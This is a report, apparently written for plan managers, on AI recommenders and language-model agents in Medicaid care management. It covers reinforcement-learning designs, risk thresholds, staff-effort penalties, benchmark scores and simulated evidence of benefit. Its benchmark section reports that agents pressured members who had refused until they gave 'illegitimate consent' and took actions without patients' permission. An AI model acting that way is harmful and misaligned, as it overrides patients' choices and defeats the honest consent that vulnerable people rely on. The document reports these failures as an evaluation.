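# Deploying AI recommendations to community health workers and care coordinators in Medicaid care management: oversight, trust and team experience

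## Who does care management in Medicaid, and where algorithms enter

Medicaid is the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes in the United States. The states run it under federal rules and with federal money, and most of them pay health insurers, called managed care plans, to arrange the care. Nearly all state programmes require care management, which consists of outreach, assessment, planning and follow-up for members with complex medical or social needs. Community health workers and care coordinators, many of whom have no clinical licence, do much of this work. Algorithms already help choose which members these workers call. Newer software recommends what a worker should do next for a member, or whether to send a text message or visit the member at home.

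### Medicaid and its managed care plans

In August 2026 Medicaid covered 65.6 million people and the related Children's Health Insurance Program another 7.2 million, according to the *Medicaid/CHIP Monthly Enrollment Tracker* from KFF, a health policy research organisation. Enrolment had fallen by 4.9 million, or 6%, in a year. It will probably fall further, because from January 2027 many adults who qualify through the programme's expansion under the Affordable Care Act must meet work and reporting requirements. Care management teams can therefore expect some members to lose coverage partway through the work, and to lose track of what happens to them.

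A managed care plan receives a fixed sum per member per month from the state and bears the risk that care will cost more. KFF's *10 Things to Know About Medicaid Managed Care* (2026) reports that 42 states (counting Washington, DC) had contracts with comprehensive plans of this kind as of July 2025. In July 2024, 291 such plans covered over 66 million people, 78% of all Medicaid enrollees. (That is more than total Medicaid enrolment in August 2026, partly because enrolment has dropped and partly because the monthly tracker leaves out people with limited benefits.) *State and Federal Tools for Ensuring Accountability of Medicaid Managed Care Plans* (2026), from MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, puts the share at 48.3% in fiscal year 2010 and 74.1% in 2023. Five companies hold 47% of plan enrolment, so one company's choice of software can affect members in several states.

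The fixed payment gives a plan a financial reason to prevent acute care events, meaning emergency department visits and hospital admissions, and care management is one way to try. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) explains that programmes typically target the 3–5% of enrollees with the most complex needs. Their record is mixed. Randomised trials in suburban California, rural Tennessee and urban Philadelphia found large reductions in acute care events, but a much-cited trial of the Camden Coalition's nationally known programme found none. Sheth and colleagues, several of whom work for Waymark, a Medicaid care management company, point to a hypothesis that nobody had tested: results may depend on which patients get help as well as on how well staff deliver it. If so, choosing patients better could improve a programme without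 adding staff, which is a large part of the appeal of algorithms here.

### What the workers do

A community health worker knows the community and links its members to health and social services. In 2017, a Pennsylvania plan placed three women in this role in four mostly Black neighbourhoods of Pittsburgh for six months. Austin and Qu (2024), in *Community Health Workers Bridging the Gap*, analysed six accounts that these workers wrote of individual members. Each worker started with a list of 120 members. The workers tried everyone three times by phone, found some numbers disconnected, and signed up 140 of about 360 people, of whom 46 completed the programme. The plan wanted at least one visit a month with each participant, and a visit took about an hour. For the 140 people who signed up, that meant ten or eleven visits a week per worker, in addition to travel, phone calls and paperwork.

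The visits led workers to help with practical problems. One man had stopped seeing his doctor, partly because the clinic was a bus ride away, so a worker found him another within walking distance. A man recovering from a stroke had trouble getting to the pharmacy, so a worker moved his prescriptions to one that delivered free. A woman's job left her no time for appointments, so a worker went through her weekly schedule, booked one and called her on the day of the appointment to remind her.

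*Community health worker team integration in Medicaid managed care* (Wennerstrom, Haywood and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2021 survey of 146 community health workers and 55 supervisors who worked for plans or their contractors. About 85% of the workers made referrals, 75% screened members for social needs, 61% took referrals for home visits, and half helped with care plans. Only 52% used electronic health records, while 35% filed narrative reports, so some of what workers know may never be recorded in a form that an algorithm can learn from. The researchers recruited volunteers, largely through professional associations and mailing lists, so the percentages are a rough guide to the workforce.

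Care coordinators arrange and track services by booking appointments, organising transport and following up on referrals. Some are nurses or social workers and others have no licence. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) already required plans to ensure that each enrollee had a person or entity formally responsible for coordinating their care. States add detail to this requirement. For example, New Mexico HCA's *Care Coordination* (2025), a proposed revision of the state's manual, would give the plan or its delegate 30 days from notice of a new member's enrolment to complete a standard health risk assessment. The assessment helps determine whether the member needs a fuller assessment and a care coordination level.

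Community health workers enter the job with much less required training than physicians and nurses, who have years of clinical education and a state licence that defines what they may do. Two-thirds of the supervisors in the survey required no more than a high school diploma, although over half of the workers had a bachelor's or graduate degree. The Pittsburgh plan gave a two-day workshop to its three recruits, all graduates with experience of community projects.

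The difference in guidelines matters most directly for recommenders, the software that proposes an action for a given member. In *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations*, Basu, Muralidharan and colleagues (2025) argue that physicians and nurses typically follow evidence-based protocols, while community health workers often have no standard guidance on which need to address first. These researchers work at Waymark, which has an obvious interest in the gap, and their claim is somewhat too broad. The profession has a nationally recognised set of roles and competencies, and 73% of the workers whom Wennerstrom and colleagues surveyed had received training in core competencies. That training covers interviewing, referral and advocacy, but not necessarily how to decide whether a member's need for insulin or eviction notice should come first.

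Care management staff work for different kinds of employers. The plan employed the Pittsburgh workers directly. In rural Appalachia, *An Emerging Model for Community Health Worker–Based Chronic Care Management* describes health centres that put community health workers on a team with a nurse and a mid-level provider (a nurse practitioner or physician assistant) and take referrals from clinicians and insurers. Community organisations also supply workers under contract. Waymark, another type of contractor, provides community health workers, care coordinators, pharmacists and therapists who work alongside existing primary care clinics. Plans pay it through shared savings, so the money saved by reducing emergency visits and hospital stays funds the staff.

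### Who answers to whom

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, writes the regulations and approves each state's contracts with its plans. CMS is not a party to those contracts, and MACPAC notes that it generally has no direct role in enforcing them. But it can withhold the federal share of a state's payments to a plan that breaks certain requirements.

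The state Medicaid agency signs the contract and monitors the plan. It must have sanctions available, such as fines or a freeze on new enrolment, but it can choose whether to impose them, and most states try informal steps first. The state cannot delegate its responsibility for the programme to a contractor. Under the federal regulation on subcontracting, reproduced by FindLaw, a plan likewise keeps ultimate responsibility for meeting its contract with the state, whatever its arrangements with subcontractors. The plan therefore still has to answer to the state if it hires a care management company that uses a recommender.

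Below the plan, arrangements vary more. The contractor or clinic hires and trains the staff, and the software may come from a separate vendor or, as with Waymark, from the same firm. In the 2021 survey, 56% of community health workers named a programme manager as their supervisor, and only 5% named a social worker. So the supervisor who reviews a worker's decision to depart from a recommendation may well have no clinical training either. The worker is often the only person involved who has met the member.

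### Whom to contact, what to do next, and how to reach them

Denise, an invented Medicaid member, is 46 and has diabetes and anxiety. She started insulin last month and has slept on her sister's sofa since she lost her apartment. She has been to the emergency department twice since the summer.

Medicaid outreach programmes typically use models that predict high cost to decide which patients to contact (Patel, Baum and Basu, 2024, *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost*). A plan can also sort the predictions into risk tiers, such as low, medium-rising and high, as California does statewide. At the Seattle-area clinics that Sheth and colleagues studied, staff received a ranked list of patients each month and worked on the top 30%. Some clinics ranked patients by their predicted probability of an acute care event. Others switched to ranking the same high-risk group by how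 much care management would probably reduce that probability. The two rankings can differ considerably. A comatose patient on a ventilator has a very high predicted cost but little to gain from a community health worker, whereas someone who has just started insulin may have a lower predicted cost and much more to gain. With either ranking, the worker who calls still has to find out what the patient needs.

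A recommender addresses that next decision. The one Basu and colleagues developed at Waymark selects one of nine actions: support for substance use, mental health or a chronic condition; help with food, housing, transport, utilities or childcare; or watchful waiting. At least three of these fit Denise. Help with her diabetes might keep her out of hospital this month, but insulin is hard to manage without a stable place to keep it, and her anxiety may be why she misses appointments. The software has to put one of these needs first, as does a worker who has only an hour.

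An outreach recommender chooses whether to contact a member by text, phone, video or in-person visit. *Test-Time Learning and Inference-Time Deliberation for Efficiency-First Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes one that weighs the predicted benefit of each action against the risk of harm, the model's uncertainty and the staff time involved. Managers can raise or lower the weight on each factor. Texting Denise takes almost no staff time, but the number may be disconnected. Visiting her takes perhaps half a morning, and someone must first get her sister's address. A high penalty on staff time therefore favours the text.

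*Learning to Compress Time-to-Control (2026)* proposes a design that would choose both the channel and the time of contact, aiming to reach high-risk patients within 48 hours of discharge. If Denise were high-risk and left hospital on a Friday, the target would be to reach her by Sunday. The paper reports no results from use.

Real systems sometimes combine these decisions. *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Care Management (2025)*, which also uses Waymark's data, has a single menu of actions that includes phone calls, home visits, benefits assistance, social service referrals and doing nothing for now. Anyone offered "an AI for care management" should find out which decision it makes, because evidence that a model ranks members well does not show that it can tell what Denise needs or whether a text will reach her.

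### When the worker disagrees

Suppose the recommender proposes diabetes support, but the worker learns on arrival that Denise's sister wants her to move out by Friday. The worker starts on emergency housing instead. A decision to do something other than what the recommender proposed is called an override. This one looks sensible because the deadline was not in any record the software could have used. Workers can also make a mistake by overriding a recommendation or by accepting one.

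Over-reliance, also called automation bias, means accepting algorithmic advice that the worker should have rejected. A worker over-relies if they hear about Friday but carry on with the diabetes plan because it is on the screen.

Under-reliance means rejecting advice that the worker should have accepted. Suppose there is no deadline, Denise's sister is happy for her to stay until spring, and the pharmacy claims show that Denise never collected her second month of insulin. A worker who dismisses the prompt about diabetes because they always begin with housing has under-relied on the advice.

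Both definitions depend on what the worker *should* have done, which a count of overrides doesn't measure. A team that overrides 40% of recommendations may be correcting a poor tool or ignoring a good one.

The same difficulty affects how researchers measure a recommender's benefit. In most programmes today, each worker ranks a member's needs using training, judgement and experience. Basu and colleagues use this practice as their comparator, drawing on the decisions that care teams recorded. This is the right comparator for a buyer because current practice is what the tool would change. Denise gets a community health worker either way, so the recommender can benefit her only if it chooses a better next step than the worker would.

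Any estimate of benefit therefore depends partly on the workers in the comparison. A tool that improves on hurried or newly trained staff in one organisation may add nothing to an experienced team in another. The recorded decisions are also an imperfect measure of workers' judgement. Waymark's own protocol bases care plans on goals that patients identify, so a record of "housing assistance" may mean that the worker ranked housing first or that Denise asked for it. It may also mean that a place had become available that week.

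## How a recommender chooses the next step for a member

Waymark's researchers published four recommender designs in 2025. Each learns from records of what the care team knew about a member at some point, what a worker did next, and whether an acute care event soon followed. The designs use these records in quite different ways, and each contains choices that a plan's managers may never have discussed.

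All four draw on reinforcement learning, a family of methods for learning how to make a sequence of decisions. Each decision has a state (the facts about the member at that moment), an action (what the worker did) and a reward (a number that is higher when things go well). A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state. Care management needs the offline version of reinforcement learning, which learns from past records, because nobody would allow software to try random actions on members.

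These methods often estimate Q(s, a), the total reward expected from taking action a in state s and continuing from there, with later rewards counting for a little less. Their main attraction is that they look ahead. If a worker finds a room for Denise, the invented member who has just started insulin, the room may do nothing for her blood sugar this week, but next month she will have a fridge to keep her insulin in. A model that scored each action only on the following week's events would not count this benefit.

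### SARSA: one action at a time

SARSA is short for state–action–reward–state–action, the five items the method uses in each learning step. Basu and colleagues trained their version on records from 3,175 members in Virginia and Washington state. A member's state in the model covers demographics, chronic conditions and other clinical risk factors, social needs, past use of health care, and help already received.

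A small neural network turns the state into nine Q-values, one for each action, from substance use support to watchful waiting. The software recommends the action with the highest value. The designers limited it to one action at a time to keep the problem manageable. Eight kinds of help can form 256 combinations (counting no help at all), and a dataset of this size would contain few examples of most of them.

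The model can make only one recommendation at each decision. In their chart review, Basu and colleagues describe it recommending housing help and chronic condition support "concurrently" for people whose poor housing made their breathing worse, but under this design the second recommendation has to wait for a later decision. A worker visiting Denise can call a housing agency and talk about insulin within the same hour, so "chronic condition support" on the screen is best read as a suggestion about what to do first.

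The reward has several parts. An acute care event counts against the action that preceded it. A fall in the member's calculated risk score counts in the action's favour, in proportion to the fall, so the model can also learn from the many periods without an acute care event. If the member avoids an event, the action earns a prevention bonus that depends on how high the risk was beforehand. It also earns a matching bonus if it fits the member's "primary risk domain".

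The matching bonus depends on agreement with a classification that the developers chose, while the rest of the reward depends on what happened to the member. If the system classes Denise's main risk as medical, diabetes support earns the bonus even if it doesn't keep her out of hospital, and housing help earns no bonus. With a large enough bonus, the recommender would partly follow a hand-written rule ("deal with the primary risk domain first") that appears to have been learned from data. A buyer should ask how large the bonus is compared with the penalty for an acute care event, and how the recommendations change when the bonus is removed.

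Before the recommender compares actions, an action mask removes any that break a clinical constraint or do not suit the member's current state, such as childcare help for someone without children. The reward also includes penalties for unsafe choices, but a penalty only makes an action less likely to be recommended, while the mask rules it out. Somebody has to write the mask's rules and keep them up to date, and do the same for the list of possible actions. Basu and colleagues expect that a state with little mental health provision, for example, may need a different list.

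### One SARSA update in numbers

In its standard form, the SARSA rule is:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the member's state, a is the action the worker took, r is the reward that followed, s′ is the member's next state, and a′ is the worker's next action. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. The learning rate η (eta) sets how far one record can shift the estimate. The arrow means "replace the old value with". The part in square brackets is the difference between the estimate based on this record and the model's previous estimate.

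In an example with invented values, the model's initial estimate for housing help in Denise's current state is −0.50. In the record, a worker gave housing help, Denise had no acute care event and her risk score fell slightly, which gives a reward of 0.10. The worker then moved on to diabetes support, which has an estimated value of −0.30 in her new state. With γ at 0.9 and η at 0.1, the value calculated from the record is 0.10 + 0.9 × (−0.30) = −0.17, which is 0.33 higher than the old estimate. The model adds a tenth of that difference, so the new estimate is −0.50 + 0.033 = −0.467. The estimate rises partly because of what followed the housing help. In a neural network, the same correction changes the network's weights, so the estimates for members who resemble Denise change as well.

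The rule uses the action the worker took next, which makes SARSA an "on-policy" method. Q-learning, a well-known alternative, would use the highest-valued next action whether or not anyone took it. Suppose the model valued mental health support at −0.10 in Denise's new state because of a few lucky cases. Q-learning would use that figure and raise the value of housing help to −0.449 instead of −0.467, so an error in one action's value would spread to the values of earlier actions. Basu and colleagues chose SARSA for this reason, arguing that it keeps recommendations in line with actual practice and is therefore safer.

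That argument is stronger for the learning than for the recommendations. SARSA, applied to past records, estimates what happens if a team takes an action once and then carries on as usual. The software then picks the action with the highest estimate, which may be one the team hardly ever chose. This seems to have happened at Waymark, where substance use support made up 26% of the model's recommendations but less than 0.1% of the teams' own choices. The estimates for that action must rest on very few examples, and on-policy learning doesn't add any. The matching bonus may also have contributed, since a fifth of the members had a substance use disorder.

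### HACO: a threshold for risk

Three preprints from September 2025 use a much larger Waymark dataset, with about 2.77 million decisions for some 168,000 people. Their menus of actions also differ from SARSA's, and most of the actions concern how to reach a member, how intensively to follow up, and when to pass the member to a specialised service. All three designs include a safety check on the choice of action.

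*Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest of them, HACO. It estimates the risk of harm, sets a threshold, and then learns what to recommend from the records below that threshold.

"Harm" here means an unplanned acute care event soon after a decision. The risk model is a logistic regression, a standard formula that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability:

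p(harm) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁t + w₂r))

The inputs are t, the number of steps into the member's record, and r, the reward from the previous step, which is negative if the member has just had an adverse event. The weights w₀, w₁ and w₂ come from the data. The basic model does not directly use Denise's insulin or her housing, but Basu and colleagues also tried versions with more facts about the member.

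HACO sets its threshold with conformal prediction, a way of choosing cut-offs from records that the model did not train on. The researchers set aside 15% of the data and calculated a risk score for every decision in it. They set the level α (alpha) to 0.10, which put the threshold at the score that 90% of those decisions fell at or below. That score was about 0.038, or a 3.8% predicted chance of harm. If future decisions resemble the ones set aside, about 90% of them will also fall at or below the threshold, however the scores are distributed.

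Basu and colleagues call α a "risk level", which a manager could easily misread. Setting α to 0.10 means that about 10% of decisions fall above the threshold, not that the chance of harm is limited to 10% or that 90% of the software's advice is safe. If every member became sicker and the company recalibrated the model, the threshold would rise and about 90% of decisions would still pass. A plan that wants a limit on harm itself has to set one separately.

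The third step fits another simple model, a multinomial logistic regression, to the decisions below the threshold. It gives each of the nine actions a probability in a given state. Basu and colleagues say that the model favours actions that preceded higher rewards, but the fitting procedure they describe contains no reward term. As written, it learns to predict what staff did when members were at low risk. This is a more modest goal than SARSA's, since a model that imitates past staff will seldom improve on their decisions. However, an auditor can read its coefficients directly to see which facts raise the probability of each action.

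### FG-FARL: a threshold for each group

A single risk threshold can affect groups unequally. If older members tend to have higher risk scores, more of their decisions will fall above it. *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes FG-FARL, which keeps HACO's basic structure but sets a separate threshold for each group. Members can be grouped by age, sex, race, eligibility for both Medicare and Medicaid, or several other characteristics.

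In "coverage" mode, each group's threshold is the score that 90% of its decisions fall at or below (again with α at 0.10). For example, the threshold might be 0.036 for members aged 35–49 and 0.050 for those aged 65 and over. Denise, who is 46 and has a score of 0.040, would be above her group's threshold, while a 70-year-old with the same score would pass. Each group then has the same share of decisions at or below its threshold, but the recommender treats two people with the same predicted risk differently. Equal coverage also does not guarantee equal numbers of home visits or equal benefit from them.

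"Harm" mode sets a limit equal to the observed rate of harm among all decisions that pass HACO's single threshold, plus a tolerance, ε (epsilon). For each group, it then picks the highest threshold at which the group's own rate of harm stays within that limit. This lets through as many decisions as possible while capping the rate of harm among them.

The size of ε matters because it sets how far the cap sits above the starting rate. In the published runs, ε was 0.02, or two percentage points, and the starting rate was a little over 1%, so the cap was above 3%. Fewer than 2% of all decisions in the data preceded harm, so the cap had almost nothing to exclude. More than 99% of decisions passed in every racial group, and changing α from 0.05 to 0.20 made no visible difference. A manager could have adjusted α in this mode without changing anything a worker saw. Managers may therefore want to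 ask a vendor to show how many recommendations change when each setting is adjusted.

FG-FARL applies the general threshold to any group with fewer than 200 calibration records, because a 90th percentile estimated from so few records is unreliable. As a result, the smallest groups in a plan's membership get no adjustment.

### Whom the threshold leaves out

The risk models in HACO and FG-FARL, which are described as safety filters, estimate the danger of the member's situation without considering the action. Denise's score is the same whether the worker texts her, visits her or does nothing. In any given state, the filter therefore passes either all nine actions or none of them, so it cannot remove a risky option and leave a safe one. The score does not distinguish between choices, although Basu and colleagues write that HACO suppresses those that exceed a risk tolerance.

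So if a plan applies the threshold strictly, the members who lose the software's advice are the ones most likely to end up in hospital. Denise's score would jump just after an emergency visit, when a good next step could matter most. In HACO's own figures, about 88% of decisions fell below the threshold, and harm followed 1.15% of them, compared with 1.82% of all decisions. These figures imply that harm followed nearly 7% of the remaining decisions, which account for about 44% of all the recorded harm. The software would give no advice on those decisions, even though the programme exists to prevent the acute care events that follow them.

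This is defensible if the software actually refers the case to a nurse. Past records may be a poor guide to the most complicated cases, so a referral could be safer than a guess. But FG-FARL's menu includes "deferral/no-op when no safe action is identified", which a busy worker could easily take to mean that Denise needs nothing this week. A prompt such as "high risk: ask the nurse to review today" would avoid the confusion.

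A plan can also leave the threshold off when the tool is in use. FG-FARL always uses the threshold to select the records the model is trained on, but Basu and colleagues make it optional afterwards. Without it, every member gets a recommendation, though for high-risk members it comes from a model trained only on lower-risk cases. Denise, who had just been in an emergency department, might then get advice that suited people who had not. Before buying either design, a plan should find out whether members above the threshold get no recommendation or one based on lower-risk cases.

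### TTL+ITD: a price on staff time

The third preprint describes an outreach recommender called TTL+ITD, short for test-time learning and inference-time deliberation. Both run when the system makes a recommendation. Basu and colleagues start from the view that texts, calls and visits carry little clinical risk but differ greatly in the time they take.

The recommender's risk model includes the action among its inputs, so a call and a visit to the same member can have different scores. This removes the all-or-nothing problem, but the scores can still mislead. If staff tend to visit the members who worry them most, hospital admissions will often follow visits in the records. A model that lacks data on why staff were worried may then score visits as dangerous.

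The "test-time learning" half finds past cases that resemble the member (200 in the main version) and uses their risk scores to set a local threshold for each action. After Denise has an emergency visit, the system compares her with people in similar situations, so her high risk alone does not rule out every option. An action passes if it is not unusually risky for someone like her. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that these local thresholds lack the formal guarantee that a conformal threshold has across a whole population.

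The "deliberation" half then scores the actions:

score = mean Q − β·(spread of Q) − λ·(harm risk) − λ_cost·(staff effort)

To get the first two terms, the researchers fit several simple models of Q, each to a different random sample of the records. The mean is their average estimate and the spread is how much they disagree. The weights β (beta), λ (lambda) and λ_cost say how heavily to penalise uncertainty, near-term harm and staff effort. The software drops any action that fails its local threshold and normally recommends the one with the highest score. (The equation that Basu and colleagues display leaves out the effort term, but their description of the working system includes it.)

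Effort figures come from typical visit lengths, Medicare fee schedule conventions and national wage data, with travel time added for in-person visits. A plan can substitute its own figures, and probably should, because a home visit in rural Virginia and one in central Seattle take very different amounts of time.

Suppose the software is choosing between phoning Denise and visiting her. The values below are invented, with β at 0.5 and λ at 1.

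| Action | Mean Q | Spread of Q | Harm risk | Staff effort | Score if λ_cost = 0 | Score if λ_cost = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.2 | −0.040 | −0.050 |
| Home visit | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 1.0 | −0.030 | −0.080 |

With no penalty for effort, the visit ranks first, scoring −0.01 − 0.010 − 0.010 = −0.030 against −0.02 − 0.005 − 0.015 = −0.040 for the call. Setting λ_cost to 0.05 lowers the call's score by 0.010 to −0.050 and the visit's by 0.050 to −0.080, so the call ranks first. The ranking switches at a λ_cost of only 0.0125. The worker's screen now shows "phone" instead of "visit" because a manager changed this one setting, although nothing about Denise, the records or the models has changed.

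The λ_cost setting determines how the recommender weighs staff time against harm. If an adverse event lowers Q by 1, a λ_cost of 0.05 makes the effort of twenty home visits equal to that loss. But the score also subtracts near-term risk, weighted by λ, so it counts near-term harm twice. With λ at 1, an event soon after the decision weighs as much as forty visits. Few managers would choose a number of visits per adverse event without discussing it, but they may well choose 0.05 from a settings page that doesn't show the trade-off.

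A recommender can legitimately penalize options that take more staff effort. The half-morning a worker spends on Denise is time that other members do not get, and human schedulers make the same trade-off every day. But the worker may not know about the penalty. They may read "phone call" as a judgement about what Denise needs, when the visit would have helped her more and ranked lower because of the staffing budget. The worker can interpret the recommendation much better if the screen shows that the visit ranked first before the effort penalty.

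With no penalty for effort, raising the uncertainty weight β above 1.5 makes the recommender choose the call over the visit in this example, because the models disagree more about visits. The models tend to disagree more about actions that staff have seldom tried, so a high β steers workers towards what the organisation already does often. This is cautious, but it makes it harder for the tool to suggest anything new.

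Changing these weights requires no retraining, which Basu and colleagues present as a strength because a plan can adjust the tool as its staffing changes. However, the tool can also start behaving differently overnight even though its models are the same. Their own results for the effort setting are hard to interpret. When they raised λ_cost to between 0.75 and 1.0, the recommendations settled on the lowest-effort kinds of contact, with an expected effort of about 1. Yet their main run, which had no penalty for effort, had an expected effort of only 0.05. Removing the penalty should not lower expected effort, so the results make little sense unless the two figures use different scales. A plan should therefore test a range of settings on its own records before choosing one.

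### Agents that do the work themselves

The Waymark designs choose from a short list of options and leave the rest to a person. Language-model agents are meant to finish a whole task, using a large language model such as Claude or GPT to read records, operate software and hold conversations. An agent could in principle phone Denise, find out about her sister's deadline and write the care plan.

*χ-Bench*, also written CHI-Bench (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026), is the main test of whether agents can do this. Of its 75 tasks, 25 are in care management and the rest concern insurers' approval of treatments. In the care management tasks, the agent plays a nurse care manager in a simulation of everyday healthcare software and can consult a handbook of 1,290 documents. It has to confirm the referral, assign a risk tier, read the chart and phone the member. If the member consents, the agent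 assesses their clinical condition, medication, mental health and social needs, then writes a care plan with at least two nursing diagnoses, each linked to goals and actions.

Another language model plays the member, and 15 of the 25 members refuse at first. One of them is Leila Khalil, a 76-year-old retired teacher with post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and severe insomnia. She will enrol only if the agent does five things, including checking that she can talk privately, asking permission before mentioning trauma, and telling her that she doesn't have to describe what happened. Any one of seven mistakes, such as starting a depression questionnaire too early or implying that enrolment is compulsory, rules out consent on that call. Even after she enrols, the agent must ask again before each sensitive topic.

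The main score gives no partial credit: a task counts as complete only if the records pass a set of automatic checks and a language model acting as judge also approves the work. The best agent on care management, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 32% of tasks on a single attempt, while GPT-5.5 completed 1.3%. Given three attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 64% of tasks at least once but only 8% all three times. The 8% figure better reflects the reliability a member would need. When Chen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 all 25 cases in one session, similar to a human coordinator's caseload, its score fell to 2.7%. A healthcare worker who had no part in building the benchmark tried five of the care management tasks and completed four.

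Chen and colleagues found 337 failed attempts in which a member refused an agent's offer and the agent kept rewording and widening it until the member said yes. They call this failure "illegitimate consent", and it is especially relevant to Medicaid outreach. A dashboard that counted enrolments would have recorded those calls as successes.

Later scores are higher but harder to compare. *When Agent Governance Helps* (Johnson and Naimi, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 completed 40% of the care management tasks without extra help, a figure taken from the benchmark's public results. The same model completed 14 of 25 tasks, or 56%, with a general operating procedure of about 5,200 characters added to its instructions. Claude Opus 5 also completed 14 with the procedure. The procedure did not help every model, as GPT-5.6 Sol went from six completed tasks to two out of 24 with it.

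These numbers come from one attempt at each of 25 tasks, so the true rate behind the 56% could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 73%. The simulated members add to the uncertainty, because Johnson and Naimi found that the same member sometimes consented in one run and refused in another, which can decide whether the agent passes. The language model that originally played the members is also no longer available. Without a replacement, agents had no simulated member to talk to and their scores collapsed. The replacement that Johnson and Naimi used for Opus 5 may be easier or harder to persuade than the original.

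*InclusionMed* (2026), an evaluation project that tested 22 models, published further CHI-Bench results in November. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 25.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 22.2% and GPT-6 Astra 16.0%. These scores combine care management with the two insurance areas, where results can differ widely. Even so, they are surprisingly low given that Chen and colleagues had reported 28.0% across the same three areas for the much older Claude Opus 4.6, and Johnson and Naimi got 54.7% from Opus 5 with added guidance. The instructions, software and simulated members used in the test evidently affect the score at least as much as the model's age. A vendor that quotes a CHI-Bench score should therefore be able to say how it ran the test and what the score was for care management alone.

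*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) shows similar trouble with consent. It turned 47 real-life patient-advocacy cases into simulations in which an agent deals with insurers, clinics, suppliers and community organisations. In one, a patient with both Medicare and Medicaid needs a new walker, and the agent must work out who pays, obtain a prescription and place the order. Claude Opus 5 achieved everything the case required in 81.6% of its runs, but it did so while following the rules in only 52.5%. Acting without permission was the most common breach among otherwise successful runs of the 14 models, and most permission failures concerned the patient's consent.

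Vasudevan and colleagues also gave two of the models a route through each case that the researchers had already checked. The share of runs that passed every test rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one model and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. For now, agents may therefore be more useful for carrying out an experienced coordinator's plan than for making their own.

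## Testing the claimed benefit before anyone relies on it

All of Waymark's published estimates for its four recommenders come from past records. No worker saw a recommendation, so the figures are predictions of what would have happened to members if workers had followed the software. The most striking prediction is that SARSA would cut the rate of acute care events by a fifth. Most randomised trials of care management as a whole have found much smaller reductions, and details of the SARSA study give further reasons for doubt.

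### A simulated fall from 58% to 46%

Basu and colleagues, all six of whom worked at Waymark, split the 3,175 members in Virginia and Washington into groups of 2,222 for training SARSA, 635 for tuning it and 318 for testing it. For each test member, they simulated one course of care based on the care team's decisions and another based on SARSA's recommendations. The simulated rate of acute care events was 58% under the team's decisions and 46% under SARSA's recommendations.

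The difference is 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range reasonably compatible with the data) of 2.2 to 21.8. The number needed to treat, or how many people must receive an intervention to prevent one bad outcome, is 1 ÷ 0.12, or 8.3, with an interval of 4.6 to 45.2. In a programme with 1,000 members, about 120 fewer would have an event, but the true figure could be as low as 22 or as high as 218. The estimated benefit was largest for the third of members at highest risk, with a number needed to treat of 5.2. The number needed to treat for the third at lowest risk was 23.4, and the interval included no benefit.

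Basu and colleagues also report an infinite "number needed to harm" and take it to mean that following SARSA made nobody's outcome worse. An average can't show that, because a tool that prevented an emergency visit for 20 of every 100 members and caused one for 8 others would produce the same 12-point fall.

The simulation study compares its figure of 8.3 with an earlier randomised trial, in which six patients had to receive a community health worker's support to prevent one hospital readmission within 30 days. The outcomes differ, but more importantly, only one group in the trial had the worker's support, while everyone in the simulation has a care team and only the choice of next step changes. If both numbers are right, telling a worker which need to address first does nearly as much good as providing the worker. That would be remarkable, and it needs stronger evidence than a simulation.

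### How the simulation works and what it assumes

Off-policy evaluation estimates from past records how a decision rule would have performed. The SARSA study does this with a transition model, a neural network that predicts a member's next state from an action and 47 facts about the member. To simulate care for Denise, the researchers would enter her starting state, and SARSA would select an action. The transition model would predict her next state, SARSA would select an action for that state, and so on. Repeating this for every test member and averaging the results gives a figure like the 46%.

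Basu and colleagues checked the transition model against what had happened to members. When they compared a member who had an event with one who did not, the model gave the first member the higher risk 78% of the time. Its calibration error was 0.08, so its predicted probabilities were off by about eight percentage points on average. That is large relative to the 12-point difference the model is supposed to detect. Some of the error will cancel out because the same model produces both simulated rates, but error that differs between actions will not. The check also covers only the actions that staff took. If the worker helped Denise with housing, nobody can compare the model's prediction for diabetes support with her outcome.

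The comparison is fair only if the records contain every important reason why staff chose one action over another. Suppose 100 members look identical in the data. Workers learn that 50 of them face eviction and give them housing help, and 30 of the 50 later go to an emergency department. The other 50 get diabetes support, and 20 of them go. Even if neither form of help has any effect, a model trained without the eviction information will estimate a 60% risk with housing help and a 40% risk with diabetes support. A simulation that switches the first 50 members to diabetes support will then show ten emergency visits prevented, although the switch would not have prevented any.

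This problem, called confounding, could explain why SARSA recommended managing chronic conditions more often than the teams chose it (54% against 36%) and mental health support less often (4% against 34%). The published figures cannot show how much of the 12 points comes from confounding.

A second analysis, using doubly robust estimation, gave a similar reduction of 11.2 points (1.8 to 20.6). This method combines a model of members' outcomes with a model of which action staff would choose, and it can still give a sound estimate if one of the two is wrong. Because the two analyses agree, Basu and colleagues conclude that unmeasured confounding is unlikely to have biased the result much. But both models use the same recorded facts, so if the eviction notice is missing, neither can adjust for it. Basu and colleagues are more cautious in their limitations section, where they acknowledge that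 nobody can fully check the assumption without using the tool prospectively, and call for a randomised trial.

The confidence interval doesn't account for confounding either. The researchers calculated it by repeatedly resampling patients, so it measures how much the estimate depends on which patients were in the test set. A larger test set would give a narrower interval around the 12-point difference even if confounding had produced all of it.

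### Substance use, housing and food

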